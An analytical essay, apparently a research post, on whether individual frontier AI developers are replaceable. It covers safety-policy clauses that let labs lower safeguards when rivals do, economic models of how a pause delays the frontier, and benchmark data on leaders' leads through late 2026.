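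Amodei's remarks about China give a more exact answer. He wrote that democracies can slow AI development only within their companies' lead over authoritarian countries, because if they slow it by "more than this amount", projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. On this view, American developers are replaceable only once their lead runs out. Until then they can delay the frontier, so they have some room to accept Sacks's challenge.

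By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI had announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said set it back competitively (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). A developer that pauses only releases can keep building more capable models internally, while a pause in training can directly slow that work.

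These decisions weaken the common defense that no single company can slow development without regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested this. OpenAI slowed its own development, at least for a time, though that doesn't show whether its pause slowed the field.

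### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several developers have written a form of the replaceability claim into their safety policies. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined how companies use "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline could be the company's previous model or a world without AI. Of thirteen organizations with published frameworks, at least six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, referred explicitly or implicitly to a baseline that includes their competitors' models. xAI had a framework but isn't among the six.

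Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, share supporting information, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

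Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework describes certain safeguards as effective for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". Meta's 2025 framework builds a similar idea into its definition of danger, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this definition means that if Meta and a rival each release a model that could enable the same attack, neither model is critical, because the attack could still happen using the other. Only a developer with a dangerous capability that nobody else has could cross the threshold. Williams and colleagues note that it's unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

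Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. By May 2025, it could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". It would then also press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund explain that before the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

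Anthropic's commitment about a clear lead is close to a test of whether the two claims are consistent. It applies when Anthropic has built, or will imminently build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it could argue strongly that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The commitment therefore covers cases where waiting would probably delay the frontier, but not cases where a rival is close behind.

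Under this rule, claiming a large lead could oblige Anthropic to slow down. The question became more pressing on November 10, when, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), an amended share filing declared the research threshold met, based on what Anthropic expected from future models. A day earlier, the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. If a highly capable model is imminent, whether the commitment applies depends on Anthropic's lead. But "clear evidence" about what rivals are building in private is hard to get, so Anthropic could be far ahead and still not be bound to wait.

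Anthropic must also explain its reasoning when it uses the risks its rivals pose to justify going ahead. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, its public risk report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the company's independent trust must approve the report. These rules let outsiders check some of the reasoning behind the replaceability claim, but don't make the claim true.

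### What must be true for total risk to stay the same

The clauses are based on the idea that a weaker safeguard does little harm once a rival's model is available with equally weak ones. According to Williams and colleagues, the company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards wouldn't add meaningfully to the total risk. The first two are hard to establish because companies keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate their models' abilities. Competitive pressure also gives a company a motive to underrate its rivals' precautions.

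Whether the last step holds depends on the kind of harm. For a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon, a second poorly protected model adds no risk only if the terrorist already knows about the first, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more useful together. A terrorist might also choose the better-known model over the more dangerous one, in which case the well-known developer's safeguards matter more than its rival's.

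The harm from accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, depends partly on how many people are exposed. A company with many users adds to that harm when it lowers its safeguards, even if its rivals have already lowered theirs. This is a particular problem for a commercial leader, which may have the most users.

The two claims are hardest to reconcile when the risk is loss of control over an AI system. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, adding a second with an independent 1% chance raises the total to just under 2%, and five such models together have about a 4.9% chance. Each developer could call its own share small. The total could be higher if escaped systems helped each other.

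Even if each company judges correctly, the combined result could be bad. One developer that drops a safeguard can give all the others a reason to drop theirs, so the least careful company sets the standard. Or each company may accept a small increase in risk that seems reasonable by itself, while nobody tracks the total. The replaceability claim can become true in this way because companies act on it. Each developer lowers its safeguards because the others' are low, then cites the result as proof that its own caution would have been useless.

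### The causal claim and the moral excuse

Whether a developer's restraint would change much is a causal question, but developers also use the answer as a moral excuse. They argue that building a dangerous system isn't wrong if somebody else would build it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because another scientist would otherwise take it.

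Glover distinguishes the excuse about replacement from the claim that one's own share of a harm is too small to count. He imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry, so Glover concludes that tiny harms must count. He takes the excuse about replacement more seriously, because if a substitute would do exactly the same thing, refusing prevents nothing directly. But a refusal can have side effects, including its influence on what other people do, which for an AI developer leads back to the argument from influence.

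In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that an act can be wrong, even without side effects, because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Neither killer made the outcome worse, given what the other did, yet it would be absurd to excuse both. Williams and colleagues describe a legal parallel in which a worker breathes asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine could have saved the worker by taking precautions, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

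Three equally advanced AI developers could be in the same position. Each could truthfully say that if it alone stopped, the other two would reach the next capability with little delay. If all three stopped, the delay might be long. On Parfit's view, the truth of its claim wouldn't excuse any company for continuing to do something dangerous together with the others. Each need not stop alone, since that might prevent nothing, but each would have a strong reason to seek an agreement with the other two.

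## How would one developer's absence delay the frontier?

AI developers are rarely as evenly matched as the three in that example. Usually one is ahead, its rivals learn from it, and they could end up with its staff and chips if it stopped. Simple models can convert these facts into an estimated delay in months. All the numbers in this section are illustrative, even those from published models, whose inputs are mostly assumptions. The frontier here includes unreleased AI models.

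### When rivals follow the leader's path

Suppose developer A is ahead, and developer B follows the same path L months later. If A would reach some capability in t months, B will reach it in t + L months. If A pauses for P months and then resumes at its old speed, A will reach it in t + P months. The capability exists as soon as either developer has built it, so the pause delays it by the smaller of P and L, or min(P, L).

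Suppose A leads B by three months. If A pauses for a month and a half, it is still ahead when it resumes, and the frontier is delayed by a month and a half. If A pauses for six months, B catches up after three months and takes the lead, so the frontier is delayed by only three months. The remaining three months of the pause delay only A. If A stopped permanently, the frontier would also be delayed by three months.

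If B pauses instead, the frontier isn't delayed, because A is still advancing it. On this model, at any given date, at most one of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI could delay the frontier by stopping alone.

But B's pause lengthens A's lead, which gives A more room to pause later. Suppose a third developer, C, is four months behind B. Alone, A can delay the frontier by at most three months, and B can't delay it at all. If both stop, nobody passes A's level for seven months. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic, the pair that Sacks challenged, could each be nearly replaceable alone but not together.

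### When anyone might get there first

Economists who study innovation often use a model in which luck decides the winner. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm pays for research and gets a random completion date, and the first to finish takes the prize. A firm's arrival rate is roughly its chance of succeeding in the next month if no firm has yet. The rates are constant and the firms' luck is independent, so the arrival rate for the whole field is the sum of the firms' rates.

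If developer i succeeds at rate r_i and all developers together have a combined rate of R, the expected wait for the first success is 1/R. Without developer i, it is 1/(R - r_i). Suppose five developers have equal rates and the expected wait is 24 months. Each then has a rate of 1/120 per month. Removing one leaves a total rate of 4/120, so the expected wait rises to 30 months. Removing a developer with 40% of the total rate would instead raise it to 40 months.

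A pause delays the frontier less than a permanent exit, since the developer may return before anybody succeeds. The expected delay from a pause of P months is the delay from a permanent exit multiplied by 1 - e^(-(R - r_i)P). For the developer with 40% of the total rate, a permanent exit delays the frontier by an expected 16 months, and a six-month pause delays it by about 2.2 months.

In this model, no developer is completely replaceable. Even one with 5% of the total rate would add about 1.3 months to the wait if it left, so any of the five American developers could delay the frontier by leaving, whether or not it was ahead.

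### Why the two models disagree

The random-arrival model assumes that past work doesn't matter, so a developer that has worked on a problem for three years is no closer to solving it than one that started yesterday with the same arrival rate. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under this assumption "no firm can ever pull ahead". Some developers are faster than others, but none has a lead that can be measured in months. In the first model, by contrast, the outcome depends on past work, not luck, so a developer that is behind can never arrive first unless the leader slows down.

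Real research has elements of both. In Doraszelski's (2003) *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, a firm's chance of success depends on its current effort and the knowledge it has built up. Fudenberg and colleagues divide a race into two stages, and a firm with less experience can get lucky in the first and jump ahead.

For AI, which model of delay fits better depends on the capability. If developers can reach it by training larger models with known methods, each will probably get there in turn, and min(P, L) is a reasonable guide. If the capability needs an idea that nobody has had yet, each developer's share of the research matters more than its place in the queue. If breakthroughs are as rare as Anthropic suggested in June, a leader with a short lead could be replaceable for the next model generation but much less so for the next breakthrough. A developer in fifth place could matter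 for the breakthrough even though its absence would have no effect on the next generation.

### What both models leave out

Both calculations assume that the remaining developers would carry on as before, but some of their progress comes from the leader's spillovers, such as its papers and model outputs. Lawfare describes AI knowledge as "leaky" and argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the same reasoning in its proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*. It expects that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

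In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how this dependence affects one country's lead over another. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader. This learning closes a fixed share d of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it catches up because it has less left to learn. If the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower draws level after ln(1 + u)/d months, where u = dG/a is the ratio of borrowed progress to its own at that point. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, catching up takes (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times as long as the original lead.

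If the follower borrowed nothing from a leader three months ahead, it needs exactly three months to catch up, and min(P, L) is right. It needs about 3.3 months if a fifth of its progress came from the leader, 4.2 if half did, and 6.0 if four fifths did. So a developer that is only three months ahead on every test could still delay the frontier by more than three months.

Gan's main scenario starts with a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, both judged by the AI Futures Project. Fitting those figures requires assuming that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. Nobody has measured that share, and it is probably lower when the leader is one company among several, because a follower could still learn from the others if the leader stopped.

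The effect of competitive pressure is harder to estimate. Doraszelski cites the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998.

In theory, losing a competitor can make the remaining firms invest either more or less. In Loury's model, firms pay for their research up front, and each invests more when it has fewer competitors, though never enough to bring the first success forward. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption by having firms keep paying until one of them succeeds. Losing a competitor then makes the others spend less, because the race is likely to last longer and a high monthly budget would cost more in total.

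In the earlier example with five equal developers, losing one raised the expected wait from 24 months to 30. That wait becomes about 27 months if the remaining four each work 10% harder, and about 33 if they each ease off by 10%. AI developers have both kinds of costs, since they sign long contracts for chips and pay for staff and electricity as they go.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) presents a model of AI companies that supports Lee and Wilde's view. In the model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses human experts. A common limit on the share of compute they spend on research would extend this to 69 months, and Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less. The 51-month difference is the effect of a rule that binds all three labs, so it is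 weak evidence of how replaceable any one of them is.

Rivals might also decide to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that the same disaster would ruin. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. In one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behavior that neither firm gains by abandoning, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. Both may then pause until safety research has caught up too. The delay is then longer than the lead, because the rival stops at the point where min(P, L) assumes it will take over. This equilibrium exists only if the danger is great enough. When the danger is small, both firms race, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible.

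Reallocation shortens the delay, as staff, chips, customers and investment move from the stopped developer to its rivals. In Gan's main scenario, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months. Other evidence bears on how much would actually move, and how fast.

| What changes | Effect on the delay | Largest when |
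|---|---|---|
| Rivals lose spillovers | Longer | They relied on the developer's methods or model outputs |
| Competitive pressure weakens | Longer | They were spending mainly to keep up with it |
| Rivals also hold back | Longer | They fear the same disaster, or a government restricts them |
| Rivals have a better chance of winning | Shorter | They pay for most of their research in advance |
| Staff, chips, customers and money move | Shorter | Most of them go quickly to a close rival |
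| The paused developer's compute keeps growing | Shorter for later capabilities | It resumes at full speed |

### An example with all the terms

Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B and twelve months away from some capability, so B would reach it in 15 months. A then shuts down for good. B had been getting a fifth of its progress from A's work, and it loses that. Losing its main competitor also slows B by a net 5%, but B hires some of A's staff and rents some of A's chips, which makes it 15% faster. B doesn't hold back for safety reasons.

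| Change, added one at a time | B's speed compared with before | B arrives after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 15.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Lost spillovers | 0.80 | 18.8 months | 6.8 months |
| Weaker competition | 0.76 | 19.7 months | 7.7 months |
| Reallocation | 0.87 | 17.2 months | 5.2 months |

In general, the delay is (t + L)/m - t, where t is the time the leader would have needed, L is its lead, and m is the next developer's new speed as a multiple of its old one. The example slightly overstates the delay from lost spillovers, since B could keep learning from A's existing work until it caught up. It also assumes that staff and chips move on the first day, which understates the delay.

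To avoid any delay, B would have to become 25% faster than it was before A stopped. Because B would also lose the spillovers and the competition, it would need a boost of about 65% from A's staff and chips. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. On that assumption, if only chips moved from A to B, B would need about 2.7 times its previous research compute. For the 15% boost in the example, it would need only about a third more compute than before.

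For distant capabilities, the change in B's speed matters more than A's lead. With the numbers in the table, a capability that A would have reached in 36 months arrives 8.6 months late. If reallocation makes B 50% faster instead of 15%, the nearer capability is only 1.2 months late, and the distant one arrives almost two months early. A developer's exit could therefore speed up the field in the long run if its staff and chips became more productive at a rival, which would be the strongest case for replaceability.

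### Pausing, shutting down and never having existed

A developer that pauses keeps its models, most of its staff and its chips. Suppose A pauses for two months and its rivals get none of its resources. B slows to 76% of its old speed and covers about a month and a half of the three-month gap. A is still ahead when it resumes, so the frontier is delayed by exactly two months whether or not B slows. The other terms affect only how much of its lead A keeps. In a six-month pause they also affect the delay, because B needs almost four months to catch up instead of three.

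A lab can make up some of the delay after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months even while its research is stopped. A lab that starts a year late can therefore follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still uses half, it progresses faster than it would have a year earlier. Under these assumptions, a one-year pause at the start of the 18-month period delays the next capability by a year but the last one by only about five months. A pause that delays the frontier by a year may therefore give safety researchers less than an extra year before the most dangerous systems arrive.

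Slowing down can delay the frontier more than pausing if rivals depend heavily on the leader. In Gan's two-country scenario, a leader that cuts research from 50% of its compute to about 0.85% reaches the scenario's endpoint after 47 months instead of 18, and the follower catches up only then. If the leader cuts research to 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

In the same scenario, a leader that pauses for three years and then restarts still finishes first, in month 39.6. The follower passes the level where the leader stopped after a year, but then has nobody to copy and advances at only about 13% of the speed the leader would manage. The last milestone is reached almost 22 months late, whereas min(P, L) would give a delay of six months, equal to the leader's initial lead.

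A developer that shuts down cannot return and overtake its rivals. By Gan's equations, if the leader left for good, the follower would need about 48 months to reach the last milestone, a delay of 30 months. The delay depends heavily on spillovers. It would be close to the leader's lead if rivals get little of their progress from the leader, but if they get four fifths of it that way, the replaceability claim is badly wrong. The scenario also leaves out reallocation of staff and compute and has only one follower, and both omissions overstate the delay for a single American company with several close rivals. In practice, a shutdown would release much more staff and compute than a pause, and the recipients could keep them.

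If a developer had never existed, its rivals would lack everything they have learned from it, including methods they use and the knowledge that something works, which they would keep after a shutdown. But its people and money would have been elsewhere all along. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and without Anthropic some of them might have stayed there and sped up OpenAI's progress. No formula based on today's lead can estimate the delay, because the comparison has to cover the whole history of the field, including companies that might have started in the developer's absence.

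A company's past effect can also be much larger than its present one. Anthropic could have sped up the field considerably and still be fairly easy to replace today, partly because its rivals learned so much from it.

### Would anyone else have scaled up language models?

People who discuss AI safety on internet forums have argued for years about what would have happened without OpenAI. One view is that it might have taken many years, perhaps decades, for anyone else to persist in building larger language models. Many academics doubted the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing, and testing whether scaling worked was very expensive. An unfashionable field can also stall for a long time, as neural networks once did.

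Others put more weight on individuals than on companies. Small teams made many of the breakthroughs while pursuing ideas that were unpopular at the time. If Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the first GPT models, had worked on something else, it isn't obvious that another researcher would have had the same idea a month later.

One reply is that progress wasn't inevitable in the past, but language models are now so promising that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all disappeared, the field would lose a year or two and other companies would take their place. Both views can be right, since OpenAI may have been hard to replace when few people believed in scaling and become easy to replace once everybody did.

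Another participant thinks that losing those three companies would still set the field back five to ten years. The participant's example is o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason through problems step by step. Many researchers had been experimenting with the idea, but they invested heavily in it only after OpenAI showed that it worked. On this view, the three companies' lead is longer than it looks because their followers rely on them to learn which ideas work. Gan's formula quantifies the same point.

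The o1 example is good evidence that one demonstration can lead a whole field to follow, but weaker evidence for a delay of five to ten years. Rivals were able to copy o1 because they already had the staff, the chips and some of the idea, so one of them might have produced a similar demonstration before long. The estimate is also for three companies leaving together, which can cause far more delay than any one of them leaving alone, as the example with A, B and C showed.

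A different reply is that a late start would have led to faster progress afterward. Chips would have kept improving, so whoever eventually scaled up language models could have done so very quickly. Gan's calculation, in which a year's delay shrinks to five months, uses the same reasoning. But demand for language models is one reason Nvidia and its suppliers invested so much in better chips, so without the boom, late starters would have had less compute. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab does, which is more plausible for one company's short pause than for a world in which nobody had scaled up language models.

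These estimates are informed guesses, since nobody can rerun history to test them. The argument about timing is more useful than the numbers, because it explains how the same company could have been essential in 2019 and replaceable in 2026.

### When AI does the research

All of these terms change if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. A month's delay would then cover a much larger step in capability. In Gan's scenario, research with the final model is ten times as fast as with the first, given the same compute. The leader takes about 15 months to get through the first half of the capability range and about three to get through the second. A developer with a three-month lead could therefore hold back very little capability by stopping early, but half the range by stopping late.

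The same gap in capability would also become easier to close. Gan considers a pause agreed by both countries, during which their compute keeps growing. A follower that breaks the agreement at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months. A leader that wants to use its lead for a pause therefore can't assume that the follower would take as long to catch up later in the pause as at the start.

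Spillovers from the leader to its rivals could grow or shrink. A rival that steals a model able to do research gains the technology and can also use it to do more research, and a rival that trains on the model's outputs may gain some of the same ability. But a developer that keeps its best models to itself gives rivals less to learn from. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The group expects that developers would then often release a model to the public before they could use it for research. The rule would slow the leader's own research, but it might also give rivals more to learn from.

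If AI systems did more of the research, rivals would probably put a stopped developer's resources to use faster, and chips would matter more than people. A researcher who changes employers needs time to learn new systems and may have to leave the most valuable knowledge behind. Chips can run a rival's AI systems that do research as soon as the rival has access to the chips. The stopped developer's own models would be harder to replace, unless it sold or published them.

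Competition may also become harder to restrain, because much of the progress would be hidden. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to capabilities that rivals can see only after a delay. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before rivals respond, and the more tempting it is to race while others hold back.

In the random-arrival model, a developer with much better internal models could account for a larger share of the total rate. If its share rose from 40% to 60% and the expected wait stayed at 24 months, its exit would raise the wait to 60 months instead of 40. The leader would be harder to replace, even with the same lead on public tests.

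The strength of these effects is uncertain. Amodei already sees a drastic speedup, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, is more cautious. Its August report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, found good evidence that companies are moving quickly toward fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far this will speed up capabilities. If chips limit the pace, even excellent AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish, and a rival with enough compute could replace the leader sooner.

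## How large is the leader's lead?

Between September 2024 and June 2026, the developer with the best released model was typically about three and a half months ahead of the next developer, though the lead ranged from about two weeks to seven months. This estimate compares the dates on which different developers reached the same test score, and it leaves out models that developers have built but not released. If rivals keep up their pace, a leader that stopped could delay the frontier by no more than its lead.

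### From scores to months

A five-point gap in scores is not enough to predict how long the second developer will need to close it. The most direct way to measure the lead is to wait for the first model from another developer that scores at least as high as the leader's, then count the months between the two releases.

Measuring the leader's lead over time requires a scale that works for models released years apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

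The best score rose by about 6 points a year until OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then it has risen by about 14 points a year. The table applies the direct method to every model that took first place in the faster period, using the dates and scores that Epoch published in September 2026. It also includes GPT-4 for comparison.

| Model in first place | Released | Score | Next developer to match it | Lead in months |
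|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 126.2 | Anthropic, February 2024 | 11.6 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | Google DeepMind, March 2025 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | March 2025 | 144.6 | OpenAI, April 2025 | 0.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.1 | Google DeepMind, November 2025 | 7.1 |
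| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | 147.5 | Google DeepMind, November 2025 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | Google DeepMind, November 2025 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 2025 | 150.3 | Google DeepMind, November 2025 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | 153.1 | OpenAI, December 2025 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 155.1 | Anthropic, April 2026 | 4.1 |
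| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | 156.2 | Anthropic, May 2026 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 158.6 | Anthropic, June 2026 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 161.7 | Anthropic, June 2026 | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 162.5 | Nobody by mid-August | More than 2 |

The median lead is 3.4 months, excluding GPT-4 and the unfinished last row. Google DeepMind's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days before OpenAI released a better model. The twelve figures aren't independent, since Gemini 3 Pro ended four of OpenAI's leads on the same day.

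o3's seven-month lead is partly a result of the rule, which doesn't count near ties. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 less than three months later, and Epoch's margin of error for Grok 4 covers more than three points. Most people would call that a tie, and counting it as one would cut the lead from 7.1 months to 2.8. Claude Opus 4.6 came even closer to GPT-5.2 Pro, falling 0.09 points short after eight weeks.

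The order of the top two can be just as uncertain. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, which still put OpenAI first in June 2026. In the September version, Fable 5 leads by about three quarters of a point. Each model's margin of error is about six points wide, equal to five months of progress at the current rate. The difference between two models may be more certain, because they took many of the same tests, but it is hard to be confident about a lead of a few weeks.

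### Three answers for one day

The leader's current lead can't be measured directly until the second developer catches up. There are two ways to estimate it sooner, and they gave very different results on April 23, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

Anthropic's best released model that day was Claude Opus 4.7, which was 5.8 points behind OpenAI's. Dividing the gap by the rate of progress, 14 points a year, gives a lead of five months. The other shortcut is to count back to when OpenAI passed Opus 4.7's score, which it did on February 5 with GPT-5.3 Codex. That gives a lead of two and a half months. Anthropic actually took 47 days to catch up.

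Dividing by the trend did badly because developers improve their released models in jumps. The day before a jump, a developer looks much further behind than it is. Looking back is less sensitive to these jumps but still assumes the second developer will repeat the leader's path at the leader's speed. A claim that one company is "five months ahead" therefore means little unless the speaker explains how they got the number.

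### A year in 2023, a few months now

GPT-4 stayed in first place for almost a year. Epoch AI puts the second-longest stay, by o1, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the model in first place has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

Those figures count models rather than companies, so they include cases where a company overtook itself, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took first place from GPT-5.4 Pro. The seven-week median therefore makes the leading company look more replaceable than it is. OpenAI stayed in first place for six months, from December 2025 to June 2026, with four successive models. By the dates in Epoch's September data, first place passed from one company to another only nine times between February 2024 and June 2026.

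Leads have also shrunk less in ability than in time. At today's rate of 14 points a year, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points, a gain that took seven months at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. GPT-4's lead of almost a year would equal about five months at today's rate, which is not much longer than several of the leads in the table.

A lead in months is easier to picture as a difference in task length. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks models can manage was doubling about every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the four months Anthropic had reported in June. At that rate, a lead of L months means the leader's model can manage tasks 2^(L/3.6) times as long. A three-month lead gives a factor of about 1.8, so if the second developer's model manages ten-hour tasks, the leader's manages 18-hour ones. A six-week lead gives a factor of about 1.3. Epoch's index implies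 a roughly similar doubling time. Five points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of METR's measure when Epoch launched it, and a five-point gain now takes a little over four months.

Amodei used a similar estimate in November to explain how much Anthropic gave up by holding back. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the weights are the numbers that make up the finished model. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

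The table supports Amodei's estimate for the top two developers. A six-week delay would have erased three of the twelve completed leads and left the leader in front in the other nine. It would have been a real sacrifice, as Amodei wrote, but usually not enough to lose first place. By the formula min(P, L), it would also have delayed the frontier by the full six weeks in those nine cases. So the closeness of the race suggests that slowing down is a sacrifice for the leader, but doesn't imply that slowing down for six weeks would have no effect.

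### First places in October and November 2026

Epoch's September data end in August. For the months since then, the best-known ranking is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. Version 5 of the index, launched on October 27, is a weighted average of nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each making up a quarter of the weight. First place changed twice in the two weeks after the launch.

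| Date in 2026 | First place | Score | Best model from another developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 57 |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google DeepMind) | 59 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 62 or more | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google DeepMind) | 60 |
| November 17 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 62 or more | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 62 |

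Gemini 4 Carbon led for 12 days. Only selected users had access to it at launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so for most people the best available model was still Anthropic's. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then overtook Carbon but not Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A day later Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, which it lists at 61. Carbon's score rose a point from October to November, perhaps because of a small revision to the index.

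By the direct method, OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind in this period was less than two months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Google DeepMind passed its score on October 28. Google DeepMind's lead over Anthropic was 12 days, the time Carbon spent in first place.

At the start of September, Google's best released model was tenth on the index, and its promised flagship was more than two months late. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that many industry insiders doubted the company could still catch up. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, mocked it: "gemini who?" Eight weeks later Google was first. It had presumably been working on the Gemini 4 models for much of that time, so it was closer to the lead than its ranking indicated.

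### The same models with different questions

A lead can also appear or vanish because the testers change the test. On September 30, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were tied at 53 points on Artificial Analysis' index (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later, under version 5 of the index, Astra had 57 and Argon had 50.

Claude Fable 5.1 lost its lead in a similar way. When Anthropic released it on September 1, it scored 66 in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 61. GPT-6 Astra came out soon afterward and at first scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on the index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Fable 5.1 was therefore about five points ahead of Astra. Artificial Analysis then revised the index, and by September 9 the two models were level (*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable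 5.1*, 2026). On version 5 of the index, Fable 5.1 scores only 50, seven points behind Astra.

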